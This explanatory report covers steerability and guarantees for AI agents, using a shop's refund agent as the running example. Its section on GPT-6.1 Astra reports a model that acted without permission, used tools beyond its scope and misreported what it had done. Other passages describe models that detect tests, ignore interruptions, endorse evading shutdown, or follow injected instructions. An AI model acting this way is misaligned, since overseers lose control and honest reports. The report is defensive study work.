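# Steerability and Verifiable Guarantees in Agentic AI: What Is Missing and the Architectures Proposed to Supply It

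## What steerability and guarantees are, and why agents lack them

An AI agent is a language model that a computer program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out with a tool and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Agents answer support requests, edit software and fill in web forms. Their use rose sharply in 2025, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Doubts about agents' reliability and security have since become a barrier to adopting them.

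Much of that doubt concerns two properties, steerability and verifiable guarantees. Steerability is how reliably the people entitled to direct an agent can change what it does, before or during a task, without causing other, unwanted changes. A verifiable guarantee is a claim about all of an agent's behaviour within a stated scope, backed by a proof or a quantified bound that someone else can check. Today's agents follow directions much of the time, but there are almost no guarantees about the behaviour of the models inside them.

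### The agent loop

For example, a shop might use a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, combines the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a description of the tools for looking up orders and issuing refunds into one text. From this text, the model produces a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text (kettle, £40, delivered three days ago). The model then produces a request to refund £40. The harness sends the payment and adds the confirmation to the text, and the model writes a reply to the customer. The ordered record of these actions and their results is called the trace.

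*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the loop formally. At step t, the agent receives an observation o_t and retrieves relevant stored memory m_t. The model, written π, then proposes an action a_t ~ π(· | o_t, m_t). The "~" means that the action is drawn at random, with the probability of each possible action determined by the observation and the memory. A validator checks the proposal, and carrying it out changes both the environment and the memory for step t + 1.

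Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, gives much the same loop as a short algorithm, with a cap on the number of steps and a fallback for when the cap is reached. He stresses that tool execution is separate from the model. The model in the shop only produces text that requests a refund, and the harness turns that text into a payment. This separation matters because a program can block the request before the harness makes the payment.

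In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that reliability is "first and foremost" a property of the architecture around the model, which validates, bounds and records what the model proposes. He supports this with design reasoning and an invented example of an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles. The paper therefore argues for where to focus effort, but doesn't measure how much that effort improves reliability.

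### What it means to steer an agent

Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent to stop refunding opened headphones. A steerable agent stops those refunds, even in conversations already under way, and handles other claims, such as those for broken kettles, as before. An agent that responded by refusing every claim would also stop the headphone refunds, but it would fail the manager by changing how it treats cases she never mentioned.

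Steerability also depends on who gives the order. The manager is allowed to change the refund rules, but customers aren't, so an agent that any persuasive customer can talk into a more generous policy is less steerable, even though more people can influence it.

### Three grades of assurance

A guarantee starts from a specification, a precise statement of which traces or outcomes are acceptable. "Treat customers fairly" is too vague. "Total refunds on an order never exceed the amount paid" is precise enough, because anyone with the trace and the order record can check whether it was true. Casper and Mindermann use an old distinction from systems engineering between verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that it is the right system to build. A shop could verify that its agent obeys the refund cap and then learn that customers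 had wanted replacements instead of refunds.

Evidence that an agent meets a specification can be tests that found no failure, a statistical bound, or a proof, and these differ considerably in strength.

Tests are the weakest of these. If the shop runs 200 practice conversations and no refund exceeds the amount paid, it learns only that those 200 went well. The agent could still fail in many ways that nobody thought to test. Casper and Mindermann note that red teams, people whose job is to provoke failures, sometimes miss vulnerabilities, and cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 production AI systems.

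A statistical bound limits how often an agent fails, at a stated confidence, provided the practice conversations are independent draws from the same population as the real ones. If the failure rate is p, then n practice conversations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n. So 200 practice conversations without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.5% of conversations fail. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such conversations, and fewer than one in a million takes about three million.

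The condition that practice and real conversations come from the same population is harder to meet than the sample size. Real customers change with the season, and fraudsters look for the conversations that fail, which no random sample represents. Casper and Mindermann report that language models can now often detect that someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the two sets of conversations also no longer come from one population, and the bound is no longer justified, however large n is.

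A proof covers every case within a mathematical description of the system. Suppose a customer paid P for an order. The harness keeps a running total R of the refunds on that order and carries out a refund of r only if R + r ≤ P. R starts at zero, so R ≤ P at the start, and any refund that goes through leaves R ≤ P. Therefore R ≤ P always holds, whatever text the language model produces. A condition that is true at the start and preserved by every permitted step is called an invariant.

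The proof is short because it assumes nothing about the language model. It is valid for the system it describes, but real refunds can still exceed the cap if the shop's money can leave by a second route, if the harness handles two requests at once and both read the old total, or if the record of P is wrong. The specification also doesn't require that a customer deserve the refund, so an agent that refunds every order in full to anyone who asks satisfies it.

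### How the two gaps differ, and where they meet

An agent could obey every order without any guarantee that it will keep doing so. If a manager has changed the refund rules forty times and the agent has followed each change, she has good reason to be pleased with it. But she still can't show her insurer that the agent will follow the forty-first change, or that it will stick to the fortieth when an unusual complaint comes in.

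The opposite case is also possible. A shop could lock the refund cap into the harness, prove that it holds, and run a model behind it that does not follow the manager's instructions. When she asks the agent to offer replacements, it keeps issuing refunds, all of them under the cap. Most people would call this system safe in one narrow respect and otherwise useless, and a stronger proof of the cap would not help the manager redirect the agent.

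Steerability and guarantees are still related. Every guarantee needs a specification, and writing one is a way of steering. By choosing the amount paid as the cap, instead of, say, £50, the shop directs what its agent can do. Some claims about steerability can also be proved. "After the manager presses pause, the harness carries out no further tool calls" is a precise statement about traces, and an engineer can check the harness against it without any theory of what the model will produce. So far, nobody has been able to do the same for "After the manager explains the new policy, the agent applies it sensibly", mainly because nobody can write down what "sensibly" covers.

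If the manager changes the specification, a proof about the old one no longer applies, unless it covers whatever rules are currently in force. Somebody must then specify who may change those rules. Otherwise, anyone with access to the settings page can change what is guaranteed.

### Why agents lack both

The randomness in the loop is one obstacle. Two customers who send the same message about the same broken kettle may get different treatment, and a test that passed on Monday can fail on Tuesday even though nothing has changed. Alenezi concludes that traditional unit testing, which compares code's output on a fixed input with the expected output, is insufficient for agents. Developers can largely remove the randomness by always taking the model's most likely output, but customers phrase their complaints in endless ways, and no compact description of the model exists from which anyone could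 work out how it will respond to a new phrasing. A developer can prove in a few lines that the refund cap holds because the cap is itself a few lines of code, but an instruction to the model offers nothing comparable to reason about.

Instructions and data also reach the model as one sequence of text. The shop's policy, the customer's message and the notes on the order are all part of it, and nothing in the model's construction forces it to treat the policy as binding and the message only as information. When outside text acts as an instruction, this is called prompt injection, and Xu lists it among the ways untrusted content can manipulate an agent's use of tools. It undermines steerability because people with no right to direct the agent may direct it anyway. Guarantees also become harder to give, since they must hold for inputs chosen by an attacker, and a failure rate averaged over ordinary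 customers does not show that they do.

Agents' actions also have side effects. A reader can disregard a chatbot's wrong answer, but a mistake by the refund agent moves money. Xu ranks actions by how far they can be undone, from harmless read-only lookups to payments and software deployments, and argues that actions with side effects call for stronger constraints than text moderation does. Results about chatbots don't transfer well to agents, so developers need to test the agent as well as the underlying model. Casper and Mindermann cite research in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models were as chatbots.

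### How small errors compound

Long tasks multiply all of this. At Amazon Web Services' re:Invent conference, the company's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 passes through the loop leaves "about a 35% success rate", as ITWeb reported. He was introducing AWS Greenlight, a product that checks agents' actions against rules, so he had something to sell, but the arithmetic is nearly right. If each step goes well with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, all 1,000 go well with probability

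0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368,

or about 37%. For small error rates the general formula (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which means that only the expected number of errors, p times n, matters. A 1% error rate over 100 steps comes out at the same 37%. To finish 95% of thousand-step tasks without an error, an agent would need a per-step error rate of about 0.005%, or one in roughly 20,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that it had such a rate would take nearly 60,000 independent test steps without a single error.

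The independence assumption does a lot of work here, and it hides effects that pull in different directions.

Errors cluster in certain kinds of task. Suppose the agent never errs on the 90% of the shop's tasks that are routine, but errs on 1% of steps in the other 10%, such as orders with two partial deliveries. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but about 90% of thousand-step tasks finish without an error, instead of the 37% that would if errors were spread evenly. Almost all of the other 10% fail. An agent that is unreliable everywhere can therefore have the same average error rate as one that is excellent except on one type of order, though a shop would manage the two very differently.

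One mistake can also make the next more likely. Xu describes this in models trained to imitate experts, where a small deviation leads to situations that the training examples never covered, leaving the model without guidance. An agent that has opened the wrong customer's order may then make ten wrong decisions, each sensible given the one before. This doesn't change the share of error-free runs, since a run stops being error-free at its first mistake, but it makes the runs with mistakes worse.

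An agent's chances improve when it can repair its errors. If a lookup fails because of a mistyped order number and the agent tries again, nothing is lost. According to Xu, feeding criticism of earlier steps back into the loop reduces compounding errors. Garman's phrase "success rate" implies that every error is fatal, which is too harsh for lookups but about right for payments. The 37% is best read as a warning about how quickly small error rates compound over a long task, not as a forecast for any particular agent.

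### Who calls these the central shortcomings

Casper and Mindermann write that quantitative bounds on an AI system's behaviour could one day resemble the safety standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but that with current models and methods such techniques cannot give "strong assurance" about how frontier systems behave. Part of the obstacle is mathematical, since no general procedure can settle every question about what an arbitrary program will do. They still leave open the possibility of guarantees outside the model, where the refund cap sits. The techniques they have in mind include formal proofs about code that an AI has written, the scaffolding around a model and the measures that contain it.

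Two of the ten risk-management principles in their companion report on agents match the two gaps fairly closely. Runtime assurance means that an agent's accumulated state and actions continue to satisfy the properties its developers validated before release, even as its inputs and surroundings change. Interruptibility means that human operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. The report limits its controls to agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, and does not address an agent that works exactly as built but pursues the wrong goal effectively.

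Surveys of agent architecture describe similar problems in different terms. Xu lists verification and guardrails for tool actions among the open challenges and says the trade-off between autonomy and controllability is not yet well understood. Alenezi lists safe autonomy and verifiability ("how to formally certify agent behavior") as open problems. He also explains that builders cannot simply choose the verifiable design, because planners written as explicit, deterministic modules can be verified but are less flexible, while language model planners are more adaptable but less predictable. Nowaczyk includes paths for human override in his definition of reliability, so by that definition an agent nobody can overrule is unreliable however well it performs.

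All of this is expert judgement and synthesis, and none of it measures the size of either gap. The agreement carries some weight because the Singapore document's contributors include people from AI companies, government institutes and universities, who have different reasons to exaggerate or play down the problem.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A case from September 2026 illustrates the steerability gap from a developer's side. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with less human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI confirmed the decision. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release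 of new model over safety concerns*).

In the Journal's report, which appears in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Jain described two ways in which GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor. First, it would go ahead with a task without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes used external tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Second, it was not always honest with users about what it had done.

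OpenAI claimed in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. It then reported regressions in this property in GPT-6.1 Astra and still planned to investigate why, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI had no assurance that the improvement it made in GPT-6 Astra would carry over to a successor.

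Jain attributed the difficulty to a trade-off with what OpenAI calls laziness, a model's tendency to stop short when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. In the shop, an agent that asks the manager before every refund stays within its scope but saves her no work. If it looks for another way to pay when a payment fails, it avoids laziness by exceeding its scope.

The press accounts give no failure rates, and the tests were OpenAI's own, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short. Still, repeated failures are enough to show that the model does not reliably stay in scope, whereas a clean record would have been only the weakest grade of evidence that it does. The false reports may matter as much as the overreach. A manager who learns what her agent did only by asking it will correct the wrong things when its answers are wrong. She needs the trace that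 the harness keeps, which does not depend on the model's account.

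## Steering a model by instructions, training and internal activations

The shop's manager can shape how her agent behaves before any customer writes in. The simplest way is to write instructions. The company that trained the model has already shaped it by rewarding some responses over others. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also alter the numbers it computes while it produces text. (Stopping or redirecting an agent in the middle of a task needs other machinery.)

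Any of these methods can change a model's behavior too little, too much, or in ways nobody requested. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra became less lazy but worse at staying in scope. A useful measure of steerability must therefore record unrequested changes as well as the requested one.

### Measuring what a request changed

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) represents a text as a point in a space whose axes are attributes such as reading difficulty and length. The original text is at z₀, the user's target is z\*, and the model's version is at ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between z\* and ẑ. Its component along the requested direction, from z₀ to z\*, is called miscalibration, and its perpendicular component measures side effects.

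Suppose the manager wants replies two points more cautious on some scale, at the same length. Her request, written as (caution, length), is (+2, 0), but the replies change by (+1.2, +0.9). The agent delivered 1.2/2, or 60%, of the added caution she asked for, with a side effect of 0.9 on length. The steering error is √(0.8² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.20.

Chang and colleagues calculate miscalibration by dividing the error along the requested direction by the size of the request, which gives 0.8/2 = 0.4. They calculate what they call orthogonality by dividing the sideways movement by the total movement, √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5, which gives 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. A score for caution alone would not show that customers now get longer replies.

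The side-effect figure depends on the units. If the manager measured length in units half as large, the same replies would have a side effect of 1.8 and an orthogonality of 0.83. Chang and colleagues rescale each attribute so that the middle 95% of their source texts falls between 0 and 1. This makes the attributes comparable, but it doesn't measure how much a longer reply matters to a particular shop.

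They tested models on 2,048 rewriting requests (64 texts with 32 goals each) covering reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Bigger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but side effects barely improved. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The best model's median orthogonality was 0.718, and a rewrite with that score has changed slightly more in ways the user didn't ask for than in the direction they requested.

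When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal too. Its median error was 0.535 on requests that went against this association (harder to read but less formal) and 0.404 on requests that went with it. More detailed prompts, even those telling the model to change nothing else, still left large side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter model had a lower median orthogonality than any larger model had with one, so it can produce good rewrites but rarely does.

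All of this concerns single rewrites by chatbots. Nobody has yet separated an agent's behaviour over a long task into components this clearly, partly because it's hard to say which dimensions to measure.

### Instructions and their order of priority

Instructions can conflict, as when a customer asks for a refund on opened headphones and the shop's policy rules it out. Developers handle such conflicts by ranking the sources of text. *IH-Challenge*, a paper by OpenAI researchers (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), puts the model provider's system message first, then messages from the developer who built the application (here the shop), then the user's messages, then tool outputs.

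They define the ranking exactly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and take the roles in order of rank. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the i-th role's instructions, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

So an instruction from a lower rank counts only if the model can follow it without breaking an instruction from a higher one. No response can both refuse and grant the headphone refund, so the customer's request doesn't count. A customer who asks for a reply in French gets one, because the shop's policy allows it. Read literally, the formula treats everything a role asks for as a single instruction, so a customer who made both requests in one message wouldn't get a reply in French either. To avoid this, the model has to separate the two requests first, and the formula doesn't specify how.

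The ranking exists only as a tendency trained into the model, and nothing in the harness computes these sets. Models differ greatly in how strong that tendency is. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 2,323 conflict scenarios five times each on 32 model configurations, which upheld the higher-ranked instruction between 32.9% and 97.8% of the time. On average, models followed the system message over a conflicting user instruction in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user's task over conflicting text returned by a tool in only 69.6%. This is one reason that instructions hidden in data need separate defences. The three researchers work for HiddenLayer, a security company that has an interest in the problem looking serious.

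Models respected limits on topic and stance 93.8% of the time, but a ban on all tool calls only 53.2% of the time. This breakdown is more worrying for an agent than the average, because agents spend money through tool calls. When the system message also included an instruction to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance on a matched set of scenarios rose from 78.3% to 93.2%.

A real company also has more ranks than these tests use. Head office might overrule the manager, who overrules a shift supervisor, who overrules a customer. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested conflicts among many ranks, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resolved 42.7% of them correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. Errors in the benchmark can't explain these low scores, since human checks suggest that about 80% is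 attainable.

### Training on preferences and written principles

To change the tendency itself, a developer has to train the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several responses, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In preference training, the scores come from people's choices between pairs of responses, often through a second model trained to predict those choices. The usual danger is reward hacking, where the model learns to produce responses that score well even when they aren't what people wanted.

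Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model follow the order of priority more reliably. A model could score well on conflicts about passwords by refusing whenever a password comes up, so they included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. They kept the tasks easy enough for a short Python program to grade. A second model wrote the conflicting messages, tried them on the model being trained and revised them until they worked.

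After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against human attackers who adapted to its replies rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The training also lowered its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary conversations from 0.71 to 0.66, and a measure of user preference from 0.46 to 0.40.

The gains also depend on which conflicts the training covers. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked conflicts between two goals, as opposed to conflicts between a goal and a constraint. For example, one instruction might tell the model to translate a message while a lower-ranked one tells it to answer the message. Adding such cases improved two small models on tasks outside the training set.

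Chang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with the steering error as the penalty. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on requests to change either reading difficulty or formality without changing the other. Mean miscalibration fell from 0.986 to 0.294. The untrained model did about as badly as one that always returned the text unchanged, which would score exactly 1, and it copied the text in 13.2% of cases. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, probably in part because the untrained model's copies had none. Penalising only miscalibration increased side effects to 0.366, while penalising only side effects led to miscalibration of 1.463, which is worse than returning the text unchanged.

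Developers can also train towards written principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. A few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, apply to everyone. The rest are defaults that developers or users may override. For example, a model should roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse. OpenAI presents the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave.

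Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering its text-only parts. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the automated grader. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the scores don't weight the conversations by importance. The test also leaves out agents, as well as users who try to trick the model, so its results are weak evidence of how a refund agent would handle a determined fraudster.

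### Adding a vector to the hidden state

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. Activation steering shifts this list at one chosen layer while the model is running. If h is the hidden state, v a list of the same length and α a number that sets the strength, the new hidden state is

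h′ = h + αv.

The engineer gets v from contrasting examples. To make the agent more cautious, she might collect 50 cautious replies and 50 incautious ones, run them all through the model and average the hidden states of each set. Then v is the cautious average minus the incautious average. If hidden states had only two numbers, a cautious average of (3, 1) and an incautious average of (1, 2) would give v = (2, −1). Steering a hidden state of (2, 2) with α = 0.5 would then produce (2, 2) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (3, 1.5).

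The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common but keeps any difference between them, not only caution. If the cautious examples are also longer, v will reflect length as well as caution, and the manager may get the (+1.2, +0.9) result described above. Another way to find v is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as v.

As the steering strength α increases, the success rate rises and then falls. When α is very small, the replies look the same as before. As it grows, the concept appears, and beyond some point the text becomes incoherent. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of steering an answer about machine learning towards emojis. Too little strength yields a plain answer, the right amount yields an answer with an emoji in it, and too much yields a row of emojis and no answer.

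The ASTEER dataset contains about 1.4 million steered responses. It combines 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three small models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, and two ways of finding v, one tried at 45 strengths and the other at 18. A language model labelled each response as under-steered, successful or over-steered, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 600.

Steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of cases, depending on the model and method. These averages include strengths that were clearly too weak or too strong, but no single strength gave a high success rate overall. Surface features such as capital letters and emojis were the hardest to steer. The right strength also varied widely. On two of the models, vectors from the classifier method needed about 20 times the strength of those from the averaging method. For some concepts, a small increase in strength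 was enough to go from no effect to nonsensical output.

Engineers normally find a workable steering strength α by generating full responses at many strengths and judging each one. Fan and colleagues trained a predictor, SteerBoost, to tell from the first few tokens whether a response will be under-steered, successfully steered or over-steered. It does this by comparing the model's hidden states with and without steering. Its macro-F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the three outcomes, with 1 as perfect, was up to about 0.8 on concepts it had trained on and about 0.7 on new ones. It recognised over-steering in roughly nine cases out of ten, and its most common error was mistaking a success for under-steering. For vectors from the averaging method, trying only the 20 strengths SteerBoost ranked highest found a working one almost as often as an exhaustive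 search, while generating about 11% as much text. SteerBoost can't help with prompts for which no strength works.

Activation steering can also change which instructions a model prioritizes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user when the user and system messages conflicted, and that its hidden states already indicated which one it would follow. Adding a suitable vector raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. The vectors that best separated the two outcomes across all conflicts gave no comparable control, so a direction that is good for reading a model's state may be poor for changing it. The evidence comes from one model and four conflicts, and the benchmark uses rules about formatting, wording and style, which a business would be unlikely to lose money over if the model broke them.

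### Comparing vectors with plain instructions

Instructions and vectors can both be used to get lowercase text from a model. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in five domains: following instructions, using tools, solving maths problems, shortening the reasoning before an answer, and recognising unsafe actions. It tests the unmodified model, the same model with an instruction in its prompt, and six kinds of internal steering, one of them on only one model. The results are mixed, and those for Qwen3-8B are typical.

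| Qwen3-8B | No steering | Instruction in prompt | Best internal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets a constraint on the response | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| First decision about a tool is right | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| First decision and follow-up call are both right | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
| Completes a multi-turn tool task | 8.3% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| Solves a maths problem (MATH500) | 81.4% | 79.3% | 84.3% |
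| Labels an action correctly as safe or unsafe | 37.2% | 46.9% | 48.3% |

The last column overstates how well internal steering works, because it reports the best method in each row, chosen after the results were known, and that method varies from row to row. No method was consistently ahead across domains and models. On multi-turn tasks, the lead over prompting is six conversations out of 600.

The contrast is starkest in the first row. In that test the steered model saw only a question, and the vector alone had to make it follow a constraint, such as answering in one sentence or using no commas. No internal method got any model to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", which a user can simply ask for in a prompt.

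Internal steering also sometimes worsened task performance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the internal method that shortened reasoning the most reduced its length by 22.8%, and accuracy fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt reduced the length by 29.6%, and accuracy fell only to 47.2%.

On this evidence, a shop should start with a well-written prompt, and if it rents its model through a provider's interface, it usually can't access the hidden states anyway. The comparison's setup favoured prompts, though, because the constraints were easy to put into words and no user argued against them. A customer can't delete a steering vector by typing, although what he types may still offset its effect. It is not yet known how the two methods compare when users argue against the constraints.

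### Steerable by whom

A method that lets the manager redirect the agent may let others redirect it too. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to bring out behaviour that the builders disallow. Safety requires high authorised steerability, and security requires as little unauthorised steerability as possible.

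His experiment concerns instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems with very different goals would take the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, because these steps help with almost any goal. He gave versions of the Qwen3 model 76 written scenarios meant to elicit such behaviour. He added a short text to each scenario that either stressed finishing the task without interruption or required openness and acceptance of being overridden. He then used another model to assess whether each response proposed or endorsed behaviour such as evading shutdown.

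For the 30-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, 81.69% of responses did so with the first text and 2.82% with the second. The rate for the base model, which had no instruction training, changed much less, from 60.00% with the first text to 25.35% with the second. So instruction training, which makes a model useful to its owner, also made this model easier to steer in either direction.

Hoscilowicz also uses the results to question whether more capable models must be harder to control. With the second text, the larger instruction-tuned model scored 2.82%, against 4.23% for the smaller one. But that is a difference of about one response, and he treats gaps of a few percentage points as no clear shift. The large effect of the added texts is convincing, but it concerns what models write about imagined situations. It doesn't show how agents with real tools or much more capable models would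 behave.

The experiment also didn't test an owner's instructions against an attacker's. Each prompt contained one added text and nothing to oppose it, so the results show that the model is easy to steer but not whose instruction it would follow in a conflict. An order of priority is meant to settle such conflicts, and with one in place, one kind of steerability can change without the other. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, its compliance with developers in conflicts with users rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and its score on their own test of harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones rose from 0.79 to 1.00. At least on those tests, the developer gained control and ordinary users lost nothing they were entitled to.

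This reply works only if someone trustworthy labels the text by source. A provider can do that on its own servers. But anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and whoever runs it writes the system message and can also retrain the model or add vectors to its hidden states. The dilemma is therefore much more serious for open-weight models, and Hoscilowicz reviews several proposed answers.

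Developers could try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model so that an attacker can't elicit it. This might work for knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, which the shop doesn't need, but it can't prevent misuse of refunds, since issuing them is the agent's job. Developers could also release a model in a form where further training either fails or ruins it. Hoscilowicz considers this a deterrent at best, and it would presumably obstruct the shop's own training too. Encryption could in principle let people run a model without reading or editing its parameters, but it is still far too slow for large models.

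The only widely used answer is to keep the parameters private and offer the model through an interface. Attackers can still write prompts, but they can't retrain the model at will or edit its hidden states. The shop can't either, unless the provider lets it, so part of the authorised steerability passes from the shop to the provider.

### Why none of these methods gives a guarantee

Activation steering guarantees only that the hidden state at the chosen layer moves by exactly αv. Nobody can derive from that shift what text the model will produce, so the guarantee does not extend to the refund. The rule for ranking instructions does not guarantee the output either. It is precise enough to serve as a specification, but no part of the model checks a response against it before the response goes out.

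Training raises a model's average score on the situations it samples. One reason OpenAI gives for why its models depart from their written principles is that "training can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors". Another is that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and behave differently in a new situation. More training examples help with the first problem but don't rule out the second.

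The remaining option is testing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100.0% on 1,824 scenarios in which McCauley and colleagues made text from a tool conflict with the user's task. By the 3/n rule, no failures in that many scenarios would support a failure rate below about 0.16%. That estimate holds only if the scenarios were independent samples of real attacks, but the researchers generated them from templates for 28 types of requirement.

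## Interrupting, redirecting and undoing a running agent

Neither instructions nor training can rule out a bad refund, so the shop's manager also needs ways to step in while the agent is working. Suppose that on the first morning of a sale, while handling dozens of conversations at once, the agent starts giving a full refund for every late delivery. Somebody has to notice, pause the agent and correct it, ideally without losing the conversations in progress. If the correction doesn't work, somebody has to contain the agent. The shop also has to deal with the refunds the agent has already paid.

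### Noticing in time

The number of actions the shop will have to review is the agent's speed multiplied by how long it keeps going after the first mistake:

N = r × (t_notice + t_halt).

If an agent takes 2 actions a second across all conversations, and it takes 90 seconds to notice a problem and 10 seconds to halt the agent, then the agent takes N = 2 × (90 + 10) = 200 actions before it stops. Halving the time to notice would prevent 90 of those actions, while halving the time to halt would prevent 10.

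The manager needs a trace that the harness updates as the agent acts. If the harness writes the trace only when a conversation ends, she can't see a refund until the customer has left. Casper and Mindermann advise monitoring the agent independently instead of relying on its own reports.

She can't read 2 actions a second, so something has to watch the agent for her. *PAUSE* (2026) describes several overseers built for coding agents. SWE-PRM periodically has a model review the latest stretch of the trace and write feedback. SICA runs an overseer alongside the agent, and the overseer can notify the agent or stop it. LivePlan uses a fixed program to look for signs such as repetition or stagnation, and asks for advice only when it finds one. A fixed program takes little compute, but it can miss an agent that issues a different wrong refund every few seconds, because that agent doesn't look stuck.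 Periodic review catches mistakes late. If it runs every 60 seconds, the next check comes on average 30 seconds after a mistake begins, and the shop's agent takes 60 more actions in that time.

*PAUSE* itself gives guidance once, just before the agent first edits the source code, whatever happened before, so it needs no alarm. The shop could similarly review each conversation just before its first refund, which would catch a bad plan early but miss anything that went wrong later.

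### Pausing, and why the control sits outside the agent

The harness can pause an agent by declining to execute its next tool call. It needs a pause setting that it reads before every call, and enough saved state to resume. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, saves the history visible to the agent, its files, the state of the controlling program, the available tools, the settings and the counters. Without such a record, pausing cancels the work, and every customer has to start again. The shop's harness must also record any payment request it has sent that is still unconfirmed. Otherwise it may send the same refund twice when it resumes.

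The manager could instead tell the model to stop, but the model may ignore this, as it may any other instruction. Even within a single response, a signal to stop doesn't always work. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) cut models off while they were reasoning and made them answer at once. On hard problems, the models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, they continued reasoning in the code comments.

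A stop control therefore belongs in a part of the system that the agent cannot change. Casper and Mindermann cite guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator that kill switches should run on a separate control plane, the layer of software that manages the agent. In the shop, the agent's tools must not be able to edit the pause setting, restart the agent's process or create new payment credentials. An agent with write access to the harness's files could disable the pause by accident while fixing something else. (Whether an agent could have a reason to do so deliberately is a separate problem.)

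Even after an external stop, a refund request that the payment provider has already received will go through, and helper agents and scheduled jobs will continue running unless the harness keeps a list of them.

### Redirecting without losing the work

To redirect the agent, the manager needs to be able to add a message to a task in progress. Harnesses can already do this. The one described in *KISS Sorcar* (2026) delivers a user's new message to any running agent, including helpers working in parallel. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that agents should also show users important choices as they come up, so that users can do more than accept or reject finished work. It describes current coding agents' support for this as weak.

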